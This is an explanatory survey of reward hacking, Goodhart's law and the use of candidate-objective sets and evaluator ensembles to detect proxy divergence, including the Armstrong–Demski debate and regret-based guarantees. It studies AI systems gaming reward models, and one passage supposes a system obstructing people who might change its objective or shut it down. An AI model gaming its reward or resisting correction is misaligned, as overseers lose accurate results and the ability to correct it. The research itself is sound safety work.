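# Using sets of candidate objectives to detect when a proxy diverges from the intended goal

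## Proxies, Goodhart's law and the idea of keeping several candidate objectives

Developers usually train or steer an AI system with a score. The score is a proxy for the true objective, which is what the developers want but usually cannot write down or measure directly. Suppose they want an assistant that gives helpful and accurate answers. Checking a single answer can take a person a lot of work, so OpenAI and other developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and they use its predictions as the score. A reward model takes little computation to run, but it is sometimes wrong. A system that learns to produce high scores can end up exploiting these errors. The result is proxy divergence, in which the proxy keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls.

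Developers cannot measure the true objective, so they cannot detect when a proxy diverges from it by comparing the two directly. They can instead keep several candidate objectives, each of which might be the true one or a fair estimate of it, and check whether the system's outputs still score similarly on all of them. This method builds on older ideas about what happens to a measure when people start to aim at it.

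### Proxies and reward hacking

An evaluator is anything that scores behaviour, such as a formula an engineer wrote, a learned reward model, or a language model acting as a judge. Any of these can serve as a proxy, and people usually adopt a good one because it works well under ordinary conditions.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, but a designer might reward average speed instead. This is reasonable as long as the cars drive roughly as people do, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes. When a learning algorithm optimises average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes end up longer than before.

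Reward hacking usually means getting a high proxy score in a way the designers would not endorse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. Hardly any proxy passes, because over the full range of possible policies (rules for choosing actions, possibly at random), two reward functions meet this condition only in trivial cases, such as when one of them is constant. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure against a reference policy, the trusted or starting behaviour. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and they say hacking occurs when optimising that proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy did. The correlation requirement excludes scores that were never sensible stand-ins, and the comparison with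 the reference policy gives a definite threshold, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses.

### Optimisation pressure

How far a proxy can be trusted depends on how strongly it is being optimised. The simplest optimisation method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the starting policy, scores them all with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimisation pressure.

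A common measure of the pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting policy. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy is to produce each output than the starting policy was. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, if a policy is filtered so that it gives only outputs from a group that it used to produce 1% of the time, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

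Best-of-n sampling moves a policy away from the original by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n−1)/n. This bound is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so the number of samples needed to move the policy further grows quickly. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound and can be far above the true divergence. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples one draws. The formula is close to exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the samples.

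In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising against a proxy affects the true objective. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as a gold evaluator, meaning a stand-in for the true objective. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against these proxies, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Optimising against a proxy past that peak is called overoptimisation. In the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to drop.

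These figures do not apply across optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

How far a proxy can usefully be optimised also depends on how much preference data it was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in a simplified model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. In their experiments, which used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold evaluator with 70 billion, this rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much preference data supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

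### Goodhart's law and its four variants

These results are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (MIRI, 2018), illustrates all four with height and basketball.

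- **Regressional.** Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, who is 6'3".
- **Extremal.** At extreme values the proxy may lead into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest person on record, at 8'11", owed that height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
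- **Causal.** Proxy and goal go together, but pushing on the proxy does not move the goal. Someone who wants to grow taller notices that tall people play well, and starts practising basketball.
- **Adversarial.** Other agents with goals of their own learn what the proxy is and game it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Real cases often mix these variants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose designer notices that it uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The paper suggests that the robot might pour bleach down the drain. This is closest to the causal variant, since the robot can raise the proxy without cleaning.

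The variant matters, because the regressional one on its own is fairly mild. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true value rises linearly with the proxy score. If the noise and the true value have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real. Picking the highest score is then still the best policy, and more optimisation never lowers the expected true value. Their gold score rose and then fell, which needs another explanation, either noise that isn't normally distributed or one of the other variants.

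### Goodhart's curse

Even in the mild case, scores can't be taken at face value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as options that are good. In their smallest example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high.

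Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combined this result with Goodhart's law and called the combination Goodhart's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* argues that a search for high proxy scores tends to end up where the proxy errs upwards, because high scores are more common there. This can happen even if nothing in the system is hostile to its designers.

The curse is worst where the proxy is least reliable. If five actions are each worth $10, with estimates typically off by $2, and five others each lose $20, with estimates typically off by $100, choosing the highest estimate picks a losing action about nine times in ten. The problem also grows with the number of options searched, because each one adds another chance of a large error.

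Smith and Winkler propose discounting high estimates in proportion to how uncertain they are. Arbital objects that the estimates of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that a wide enough search will find those mistakes too. Whether uncertainty about the objective can cure Goodhart's law at all is disputed.

### Keeping several candidates

If a search will find the errors in a single evaluator, an obvious step is to add more evaluators. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed combining several rewards by taking their average, their minimum or some other summary. These rewards could be different implementations of one function or "different proxies for the same informal objective". The paper also warned that some bad behaviour might score well on all of them.

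The candidate set is the set of objectives still under consideration. It may be a short list, a probability distribution over many possible objectives, or every objective that satisfies some constraint, such as fitting the available human judgements. In practice, researchers often use an ensemble, a group of evaluators that score the same outputs. An aggregation rule combines their scores into one number. Disagreement is the spread of scores for a single output.

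A candidate set can help detect divergence. If the evaluators used to agree about a system's outputs and no longer do, somebody should investigate. The set can also help in choosing cautiously, for example by picking the output whose lowest score from any evaluator is highest. It can also help direct limited human attention to the cases on which the candidates differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this last use to a long tradition in active learning, where a learning system selects examples for people to label.

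Detection and mitigation are easily confused, but they need different tests. A detector raises alarms, so it is tested by counting the hacks it misses and the false alarms it raises. Mitigation changes what the system does, so it is tested by measuring the true value of the result. Either can succeed without the other. A cautious aggregation rule may steer the system away from a bad output without revealing that an evaluator is broken, and a correct alarm may leave the developers with no idea what to do instead.

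### Sensitivity to the choice of evaluator

All three uses depend on the same quantity, sensitivity to evaluator choice, which is how much the preferred output changes when one plausible evaluator replaces another. It hardly matters which candidate is right if similar outputs score highest under all of them, but if the top outputs are very different, the result depends on which evaluator the developers chose, and they had no strong reason to choose one over another.

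The sensitivity tends to be small on ordinary outputs, largely because of how the candidates are selected. Developers keep an evaluator only if it gives sensible scores on the cases they can check, so the remaining candidates will mostly agree on cases of that kind. The cleaning robot could be scored on bleach used, on visible dirt, or on whether the office workers look pleased. On a normal working day, all three scores rise and fall together. They diverge when the robot starts emptying bottles into the sink, because that case never came up on a normal day.

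Optimisation also widens the gap in less dramatic cases. Suppose evaluators A and B each report the true value plus independent noise, with the noise and true value both normally distributed with standard deviation one. For a random output, A and B give the same score on average. If we select the output that A scores highest out of 16, A's score for it averages 2.5, while B's averages 1.25, which is also the average true value. With 1,000 samples, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap grows because the search selects for A's errors, which B does not share. The true value also rises, so a widening gap is a sign that A is overrating the selected outputs, but does not prove that the outputs are getting worse.

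Learned reward models show a similar pattern. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which set details such as a model's starting weights. On held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, the models in a set were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on the summarisation and dialogue tasks, two models whose seeds differed from the first stage of training onwards chose different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Two of the sixteen outputs may be nearly as good as each other, so judging how much these disagreements matter also requires checking how badly each model rates the other's choice.

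### Four plans and three evaluators

An invented example shows what a candidate set can detect. Three evaluators, A, B and C, score some plans. The last column gives each plan's true value, which nobody would know in a real case. Each plan's spread is its highest score minus its lowest.

| Plan | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum | Spread | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
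| 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 5.0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10.7 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Plan 4 is left aside for now, and plan 1 is assumed to be what the starting policy would have done. A developer who optimises A alone gets plan 3, which is worth less than plan 1. Maximising either the mean or the minimum gives plan 2, the best of the three, so either rule works as mitigation. The spread works as a detector, since it is 11 for plan 3 and at most 1 for the other two. But the scores would be the same if A had captured a real merit of plan 3 that B and C missed, so only a check from outside the ensemble can show whether A is right.

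Suppose we add plan 4, which is worthless. It has the highest mean score and the highest minimum score, both by a wide margin. A still scores plan 3 highest, but B and C each score plan 4 highest. The spread of plan 4's scores is 1, the same as for plan 2, so there is no alarm. All three evaluators have made the same mistake, and a shared mistake causes no disagreement, even if we add more evaluators with the same fault.

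Both cases occur in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic answer that one reward model scored well and an ensemble marked down, like plan 3. They also show a long-winded reply that failed to answer the question but that every model in the ensemble rated highly, like plan 4. How much to rely on a candidate set as a detector depends mostly on which case is more common, and on whether strong optimisation makes the second relatively more common.

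## The argument over whether uncertainty about the objective defeats Goodhart's law

In a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong in 2018 and 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a system can avoid much of the effect of Goodhart's law if its designers tell it how unsure they are about the objective. The system would maximise a weighted average of a set of candidate objectives. Abram Demski, another safety researcher, replied that an average of flawed objectives is itself flawed, and that a strong optimiser will exploit it like any other flawed objective.

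Both sides relied on conceptual arguments and small worked examples rather than experiments. Their exchange still matters to anyone using a candidate set because it clarified what the set must contain, and how a system must combine the scores, for the set to offer any protection.

### Putting the uncertainty into the objective

Goodhart's law usually involves two parties, such as a company's owners and its manager. The owners know roughly what they want but can't measure it, so they pay the manager according to the share price. The manager has separate interests, and a more complicated contract may only create more ways to cheat. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, argues that an AI system is different because the objective its designers write is its goal, so they can write their uncertainty into that objective.

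Armstrong's earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) gives a numerical example. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, and spending x on a variable raises it from zero to √x. People care about five known variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. If the objective mentions only the five known variables, the agent spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest.

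If the objective is instead the expected average of all 105 variables that people care about, each unknown variable counts a tenth as much as a known one. With square-root returns, the best plan spends about 67 on each known variable and 0.67 on each unknown one, so two thirds of the budget goes to variables the original objective ignored.

Armstrong then made some of the unknown variables 40 times harder to raise. The agent left these close to zero, although people probably cared about some of them. To correct this, Armstrong changed the objective to the expected value of the lowest of the 105 variables, reflecting a belief that losing one valued thing can spoil the rest. With 40 of these harder variables, people almost certainly care about at least one, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables together. Each improvement came from adding something the designers already knew about human values.

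### The baby, the vases and the six unknown objects

In Armstrong's best-known example, a robot on a grid loses 1 point for every turn it spends away from a goal square. With no other instructions, it drives over a baby on the way there. The designers add a penalty of 100 points for hitting babies. The robot then steers around the baby and crushes some vases, which the designers also valued but had not mentioned. If they added a penalty for vases, the same problem would arise with the next thing they forgot.

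Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the rule about babies as evidence that other things are probably worth protecting too. The next version of the grid has six types of object of unknown value. The robot estimates from earlier examples that people value about one type in six, at 10 points each. Running over an object therefore loses an expected 1.67 points, so avoiding one is worth one extra turn but not two. The best route takes nine turns and crosses two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

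The estimate of one in six can also be wrong, and people tend to be overconfident when they make one. Suppose that in hindsight people value one type in three. They first tell the robot one in twelve, revise this to one in nine after it crushes too many objects, and settle on one in six after repeated reminders that they keep guessing too low. The robot infers from these revisions that the estimate is still too low, so it moves to one in three without being told. The expected penalty for crushing an object doubles to 3.33 points, and the robot takes a route that risks crushing only one.

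This step works if the designers' error is a single number and the robot sees them make the same mistake many times. Other errors are harder to learn from. For example, some objects might be valuable only in pairs, or people might need just one of each type. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, asked how a system could discover a kind of mistake that its designers had never thought to represent. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was more of an aspiration.

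### Uncertainty needs a direction

Having many candidate objectives does not by itself change what the system does. *All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) models the true objective as the proxy plus an unknown error. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in the average, and the system maximises the proxy as if it were certain the proxy was correct.

In Armstrong's example, a factory wants nails but counts straight pieces of metal. The error is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. Adding the opposite error to the proxy gives an objective that awards two points per piece of metal and subtracts one per nail, which nobody would want. Designers therefore know something about the direction of the error. They expect that maximising the proxy will leave them worse off than some default policy would. If the system rules out every candidate that conflicts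 with this expectation, the average of the remaining candidates moves away from the proxy.

A commenter objected that this penalises only the policy that maximises the proxy. The system could find a different policy that scores almost as well on the proxy and is just as bad. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information can't do much.

### The left/right robot

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the clearest example of what does make a difference. A robot can stand on a left, centre or right square. One candidate objective gives 1 point for every turn on the left, and the other gives 1 point for every turn on the right. The robot assigns 50.1% probability to the left objective and 49.9% to the right one, and it can't learn anything more.

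The robot should go left and stay there. Over 100 turns this has an expected score of 50.1, while an even split has an expected score of 50 before counting turns lost in the centre. However, if the true objective is the one on the right, the robot earns nothing, because it chose left over a difference of 0.2 percentage points in probability.

Armstrong argues that nothing has gone wrong here. Someone who cares only about the right square, and doesn't yet know which objective will turn out to be more probable, would accept a policy of following the more probable one, because moving back and forth wastes turns. The result seems bad because most things people value do not work like this, and a world with twice as much friendship but no fun is not as good as a world with both.

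Suppose instead that the rewards have diminishing returns, so that n turns on a square are worth √n points in total. The best plan now divides the turns in proportion to the squares of the probabilities. That ratio is (0.501/0.499)², or about 1.008, so the robot spends about 50.2 turns on the left and 49.8 on the right, ignoring the crossing. The expected score is 7.07, against 5.01 for staying on the left. The probabilities are the same as before, so the protection for the less likely objective comes from the diminishing returns.

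Armstrong's own version uses much weaker diminishing returns. The reward for another turn on a square falls with the logarithm of the number of turns already spent there. The robot will visit both squares infinitely often as long as both objectives have some probability. But with 90% probability on the left objective and little discounting of the future, it would stay on the left for roughly 3,000 turns before first visiting the right.

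Compromise options also help. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 points under the left objective and 0.5 under the right one. Its expected value is 0.6 points per turn, so the robot prefers it to the left square even when rewards are linear. But if another square is worth 1.5 points under the left objective and −0.1 under the right one, the robot goes there and scores lower on the right objective than if it had done nothing.

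Armstrong concludes that designers need not worry too much about Goodhart's law if four conditions hold. The system has to maximise a weighted average of the candidates, rather than only the most probable one. The set has to include the ideal objective, and not give it an unfairly low probability. The candidates' scores have to be on comparable scales, and the set has to include any diminishing returns. Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to meet, because learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses and human values are probably not simple.

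The condition about diminishing returns isn't easy either. In the comments on *When Goodharting is optimal*, one reader pointed out that it may be hard to infer how quickly returns diminish, and that candidates whose returns diminish slowly could dominate the average. Armstrong suggested rescaling the candidates, although he acknowledges in the post that every standard way of rescaling introduces some distortion.

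### Demski's reply

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, points out that a system which maximises a weighted average of several objectives is still maximising one function. If it is unsafe to optimise a single roughly correct objective very hard, it is unclear why optimising an average would be safe. The average may be closer to the true objective and so withstand more optimisation pressure, but Demski expects it to fail eventually in much the same way.

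Demski considers the average a weak incentive to compromise. A plan loses points for being terrible for one candidate, but it can still win if it is moderately better for many others. In the worst case, the true objective is guaranteed to affect the choice of plan only if its weight is more than 1/2.

Choosing the plan with the highest weighted average score across the candidates guarantees the true objective a positive score only if that objective has more than half the weight. Suppose each candidate's scores run from 0 to 1 and the true objective has weight w. The plan that is best for the true objective averages at least w. A plan that scores t on the true objective averages at most wt + (1 − w), even if it is perfect for every other candidate. The chosen plan must therefore satisfy t ≥ 2 − 1/w. This guarantees the true objective about 0.89 of its maximum at a weight of 0.9, only 0.33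 at a weight of 0.6, and nothing at 0.5 or below. In the left/right robot example, an objective with 49.9% of the weight gets nothing.

Armstrong replied in the comments that this worst case assumes the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable causes a steep loss, the average will reflect it, and the sacrifice will usually not be worth making. This is right for problems like the square-root robot, where the system can divide its resources, but it doesn't help when no compromise is available. The bound above holds whatever the shape of the objectives, because rescaling every candidate to run from 0 to 1 limits how much a steep loss can count.

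Demski agreed that the worst case is too pessimistic for realistic sets. Plausible candidates fit the same human judgements, so it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing another. He did not think this was enough, because the candidates give similar scores to familiar plans, but there are many more unfamiliar plans, and their scores vary more. A thorough search for the highest average is therefore likely to end up among unfamiliar plans, where very low scores from some candidates are outweighed by high scores from the others.

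Demski also mentioned another way to combine the candidates' scores, which is to raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results. A plan that scores zero on any candidate then has a total of zero, so it is never worth sacrificing one candidate completely. This table shows how many of 100 turns the robot would spend on the left under each approach, again ignoring the crossing.

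| Probability of the left objective | Weighted average, linear rewards | Weighted average, square-root rewards | Weighted product, linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 100 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| 75% | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| 90% | 100 | 98.8 | 90 |

Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising a weighted average of the logarithms of the scores. It therefore has the same effect as Armstrong's diminishing returns, but applies them to every candidate, whether or not people's values really work that way. Demski expected the rule to have its own problems, such as that it depends on where each candidate's zero point lies and that a zero score from even a very implausible candidate can block a plan.

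### Realizability and calibration

Part of Armstrong's case is correct. If the true objective is drawn from the system's probability distribution, and that distribution takes account of everything that could count as evidence, then maximising the expected score is the best policy. Demski accepts that this would remove all four variants of Goodhart's law. Four years later, the *AISC team report* (2023) also concluded that maximising is optimal when beliefs about the true objective are well calibrated.

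In practice, designers can't build such a distribution, because the world is far more complicated than any model they can write down. Many Bayesian results rely on a weaker assumption, called realizability, that at least one hypothesis in the set is true. For a candidate set, this means that the true objective is one of the candidates. If it isn't, more evidence may not help, because the system's beliefs can keep shifting between wrong candidates, none of which fits all the data.

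Wei Dai gave an example of how realizability could fail. Suppose some kind of computation is extremely bad, perhaps because it involves suffering, but the designers gave it a value of zero with no uncertainty. Every candidate objective then assigns it zero, so averaging over the candidates also gives zero.

Armstrong responded by defining the true objective as whatever a specified process would construct from human preferences. If the set is large enough to include everything the process could produce, it contains the true objective by definition, which satisfies realizability. Demski was not convinced, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function (a single consistent scale of value) for a process to find. Under Armstrong's definition, the designers still have to show that the process produces something people would endorse.

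Demski also asks that the system be calibrated, meaning that its estimates are right on average at every level. For example, suppose plans that the system expects to score above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner lowers those estimates, and a plan with an estimate of 0.989 may then become the top choice. Calibration deals with much of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, where selection favours plans whose estimates are too high by chance. Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning handles this variant without help, because Bayesian updating does not guarantee calibration when the true hypothesis is not among those considered.

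Calibration doesn't solve the extremal variant, because a system can't learn from experience about extreme plans that it has rarely seen. Demski therefore thinks that representing uncertainty justifies only a limited amount of optimisation, and he is drawn to methods that allow more of it as the objective becomes more certain. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* develops a similar idea, in which the cap on optimisation depends on how reliable the system's version of the goal is.

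### Vetoes and clarifying questions

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, John Maxwell defended the use of uncertainty by arguing that realizability, the requirement that the set contain the true objective, is stronger than necessary. It is enough that whenever the true objective would veto a plan, at least one candidate would too. This veto condition is much easier to meet, because the candidates can be wrong about everything else, including why a dangerous plan should be rejected.

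The condition is useful only if the system acts on the veto. Demski pointed out that a weighted average may hide the veto, because the other candidates' scores can outweigh a single bad one. Maxwell replied that if one plausible candidate scores a plan very badly, the system should check with a human overseer before going ahead. The overseer's answer will usually eliminate some candidates. The system will ask few questions about familiar plans, because the candidates score them similarly, and many about unfamiliar ones.

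Demski agreed that uncertainty would lead a system to investigate, but only up to a point, because information has limited value. The remaining candidates may eventually differ in ways that no available evidence can settle, and the system will then maximise their average. Maxwell's suggestions for this stage included forbidding any plan with at least a 5% chance of scoring below some minimum, though both numbers would be arbitrary.

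Maxwell also suggested a way to make the veto condition more likely to hold. Before carrying out an unusual plan, the system would try to invent a new candidate objective that fits all the evidence and rates the plan as a disaster. If it found one, it would stop and ask. This search could reveal a danger that the original candidates missed, but it could also produce many false alarms, since a creative enough system can probably find such an objective for almost any new plan.

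A stricter option is to judge each plan by its worst score from any candidate. Armstrong opposes this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), because a system that looks only at the worst score will give up any amount of value under the other candidates for a tiny improvement in that score. He argues that any good reason for such caution is information that designers could build into the average. One commenter replied that a driver who can't predict where an opponent has hidden landmines along every route has to plan for the worst placement, which is very close to maximising the minimum.

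### Mixed metrics and the causal variant

David Manheim, who helped draw up the four variants, agreed with Demski that Armstrong's approach can't fix the regressional and extremal variants by itself. He thought it could help with the causal variant, where changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Manheim had already studied flawed metrics in public policy in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018).

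His example is an AI system whose designers mistake endorphins, which are brain chemicals, for the whole of human happiness. With that objective, the system might fill the universe with drugged rats. Suppose instead that endorphins get half the weight and the other half goes to a measure the system can raise only by giving people satisfying lives. Those people also produce endorphins, so they score on both measures, while the rats score on only one. Pursuing the real cause of a good outcome tends to raise everything that goes along with it, but gaming one measure does not raise the others.

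Demski's counterexample was a system that assigns equal probability to two objectives, making paperclips and making staples. It could make a hybrid that works as both, but the hybrid might be bigger and so less efficient. If a universe of paperclips scores 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, it averages 0.5, so the system would prefer hybrids that score 0.55 on each objective but not hybrids that score 0.45. Mixing the objectives therefore favours a compromise only when a good enough one exists. Manheim expects such compromises to be common when the uncertainty is about what causes what, and suggested testing the idea on randomly generated causal models. He also conceded that no mixture can fix an objective that is wrong enough.

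### The cost of permanent fuzziness

Even if the mixture prevents disaster, it may waste a great deal. Wei Dai asked Armstrong whether the system would ever resolve its uncertainty. Armstrong said it would not fully, because some of the uncertainty comes from the fuzzy boundaries of human concepts, which would stay fuzzy even with complete knowledge of the universe and of human brains.

Wei Dai replied that, in that case, the system would keep spending resources on values that people might have had but don't. Over the whole future, the loss could be astronomical. The system would also have a reason to obstruct people trying to work out their own values, because they might then want to change its objective or shut it down. Designers would need some other way to keep the system correctable, and its safety would depend mostly on that.

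Armstrong considers the loss acceptable if the alternative is probably to maximise the wrong thing. He also believes that extra resources add less and less to human values, so wasting some of them matters less. If he is right about diminishing returns, this answers the point about waste, but it doesn't explain how people would correct the system.

### When every candidate leaves something out

The case for a mixture is weakest when all the candidates ignore the same thing. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a model in which the world has several attributes, people want more of each, and limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. They proved that if the system settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every attribute the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could reduce an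 ignored attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards, and get a higher score.

One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and zero diversity and well-being, for a total of 14.1. Along the way, the true value may rise before it falls.

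*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) also gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than whatever level one chooses. Formally, the set of feasible states above each level of true value must be compact. If this condition holds and some ignored attribute can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. In a published review, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS said more bluntly that the agent does arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

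In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak to guarantee harm unless the ignored attributes can fall far enough. In Neth's example, the only attributes are happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, and the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising the proxy gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than a starting point of 3 and 3 but slightly better than one of 2 and 2.

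The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every objective with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail for those objectives too. Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. Actual Balance seems plausible for many things that matter and are hard to measure, although the result doesn't show how soon the decline will begin.

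These results apply directly to candidate sets. If every candidate omits community well-being, so does any weighted average of them, and the average is another proxy of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. Demski's intuition about mixtures is therefore provable in this case. Adding candidates helps only if one of them includes the missing attribute. The veto condition probably fails as well, unless some candidate happens to rule out the same plans for another reason. Armstrong accepted the main point in 2021, writing that the Goodhart problem will always remain if the designers miss some of the key variables.

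Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can do better by holding the attributes the proxy ignores constant, or by updating the proxy often enough as the world changes. Neth objects that both remedies require designers to measure or control the things that led them to use a proxy. A more modest policy is to stop optimising when the true value begins to fall, but the fall is difficult to notice if the harm appears late or has several possible causes.

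## What can be guaranteed when the true objective lies in a known set

Much of the dispute between Armstrong and Demski was about realizability, the assumption that the true objective is in the candidate set. If designers grant that assumption, they can prove some things without knowing which candidate is the true one. They can calculate how badly a policy could do under any candidate, and find the point at which the candidates stop agreeing that further optimisation is an improvement.

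Researchers have worked out such guarantees for three kinds of set: rewards that fit what a user has already said, rewards that point in roughly the same direction as the proxy, and rewards that correlate with the proxy on ordinary behaviour.

### Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

All of this work models a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns points to each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later points count for less.

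A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each state, with later turns again counting for less. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and a robot spends its first turn in a corridor and every later turn in a kitchen. If we scale the total to 1, the corridor has an occupancy of 0.1 and the kitchen 0.9. If a turn in the corridor is worth 2 points and a turn in the kitchen 5, the policy's value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7.

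A policy's value is always a sum of occupancy multiplied by reward. The occupancy measure doesn't depend on the reward, so designers can compute it once and then use it to score the policy under every candidate reward.

### Minimax regret

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) consider a user who can't give exact rewards but can give limits, such as "between 2 and 6 points". Their candidate set contains every reward function that fits these limits. They compare policies by regret, which they define in three stages.

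The regret of a policy under one reward function is the value of the best policy for that reward, minus the value of the policy in question. The policy's maximum regret is its largest regret under any reward in the set. The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. If f and g are occupancy measures and r is a reward function, then:

- regret(f, r) = the maximum over g of (r·g − r·f)
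- maximum regret(f) = the maximum over r of regret(f, r)
- minimax regret = the minimum over f of maximum regret(f)

If a policy has a maximum regret of 3, no other policy can beat it by more than 3 points, whichever reward in the set is the true one.

A more common cautious rule is to maximise the lowest value under any candidate. The two rules can disagree even with two policies and two candidate rewards:

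| Policy | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 | Lowest value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The worst-case rule picks Y because Y's lowest score is 2 and X's is 1. Compared with X, Y scores 1 point higher under reward 1 but 7 points lower under reward 2. Minimax regret picks X because it counts a low score against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward, and no policy does much better than X under reward 1.

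Regret also has weaknesses. It doesn't measure how bad an outcome is in absolute terms, so minimising the maximum regret would still favour X even if any value below 2 meant that somebody got hurt. It also depends on which other policies are available. Suppose we add a policy Z, worth 12 under reward 1 and −1 under reward 2, and the system must commit to one of the three. The maximum regrets are now 11 for X, 10 for Y and 11 for Z, so the rule switches from X to Y, although neither has changed. Regan and Boutilier mention that the statistician Leonard Savage, who first suggested the criterion, did not endorse it.

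Finding the best policy by this rule can also take a lot of computation. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Their algorithm first lists every policy that is best for at least one reward in the set, because only these can produce the maximum regret. Its running time is proportional to the length of that list, which can be very long.

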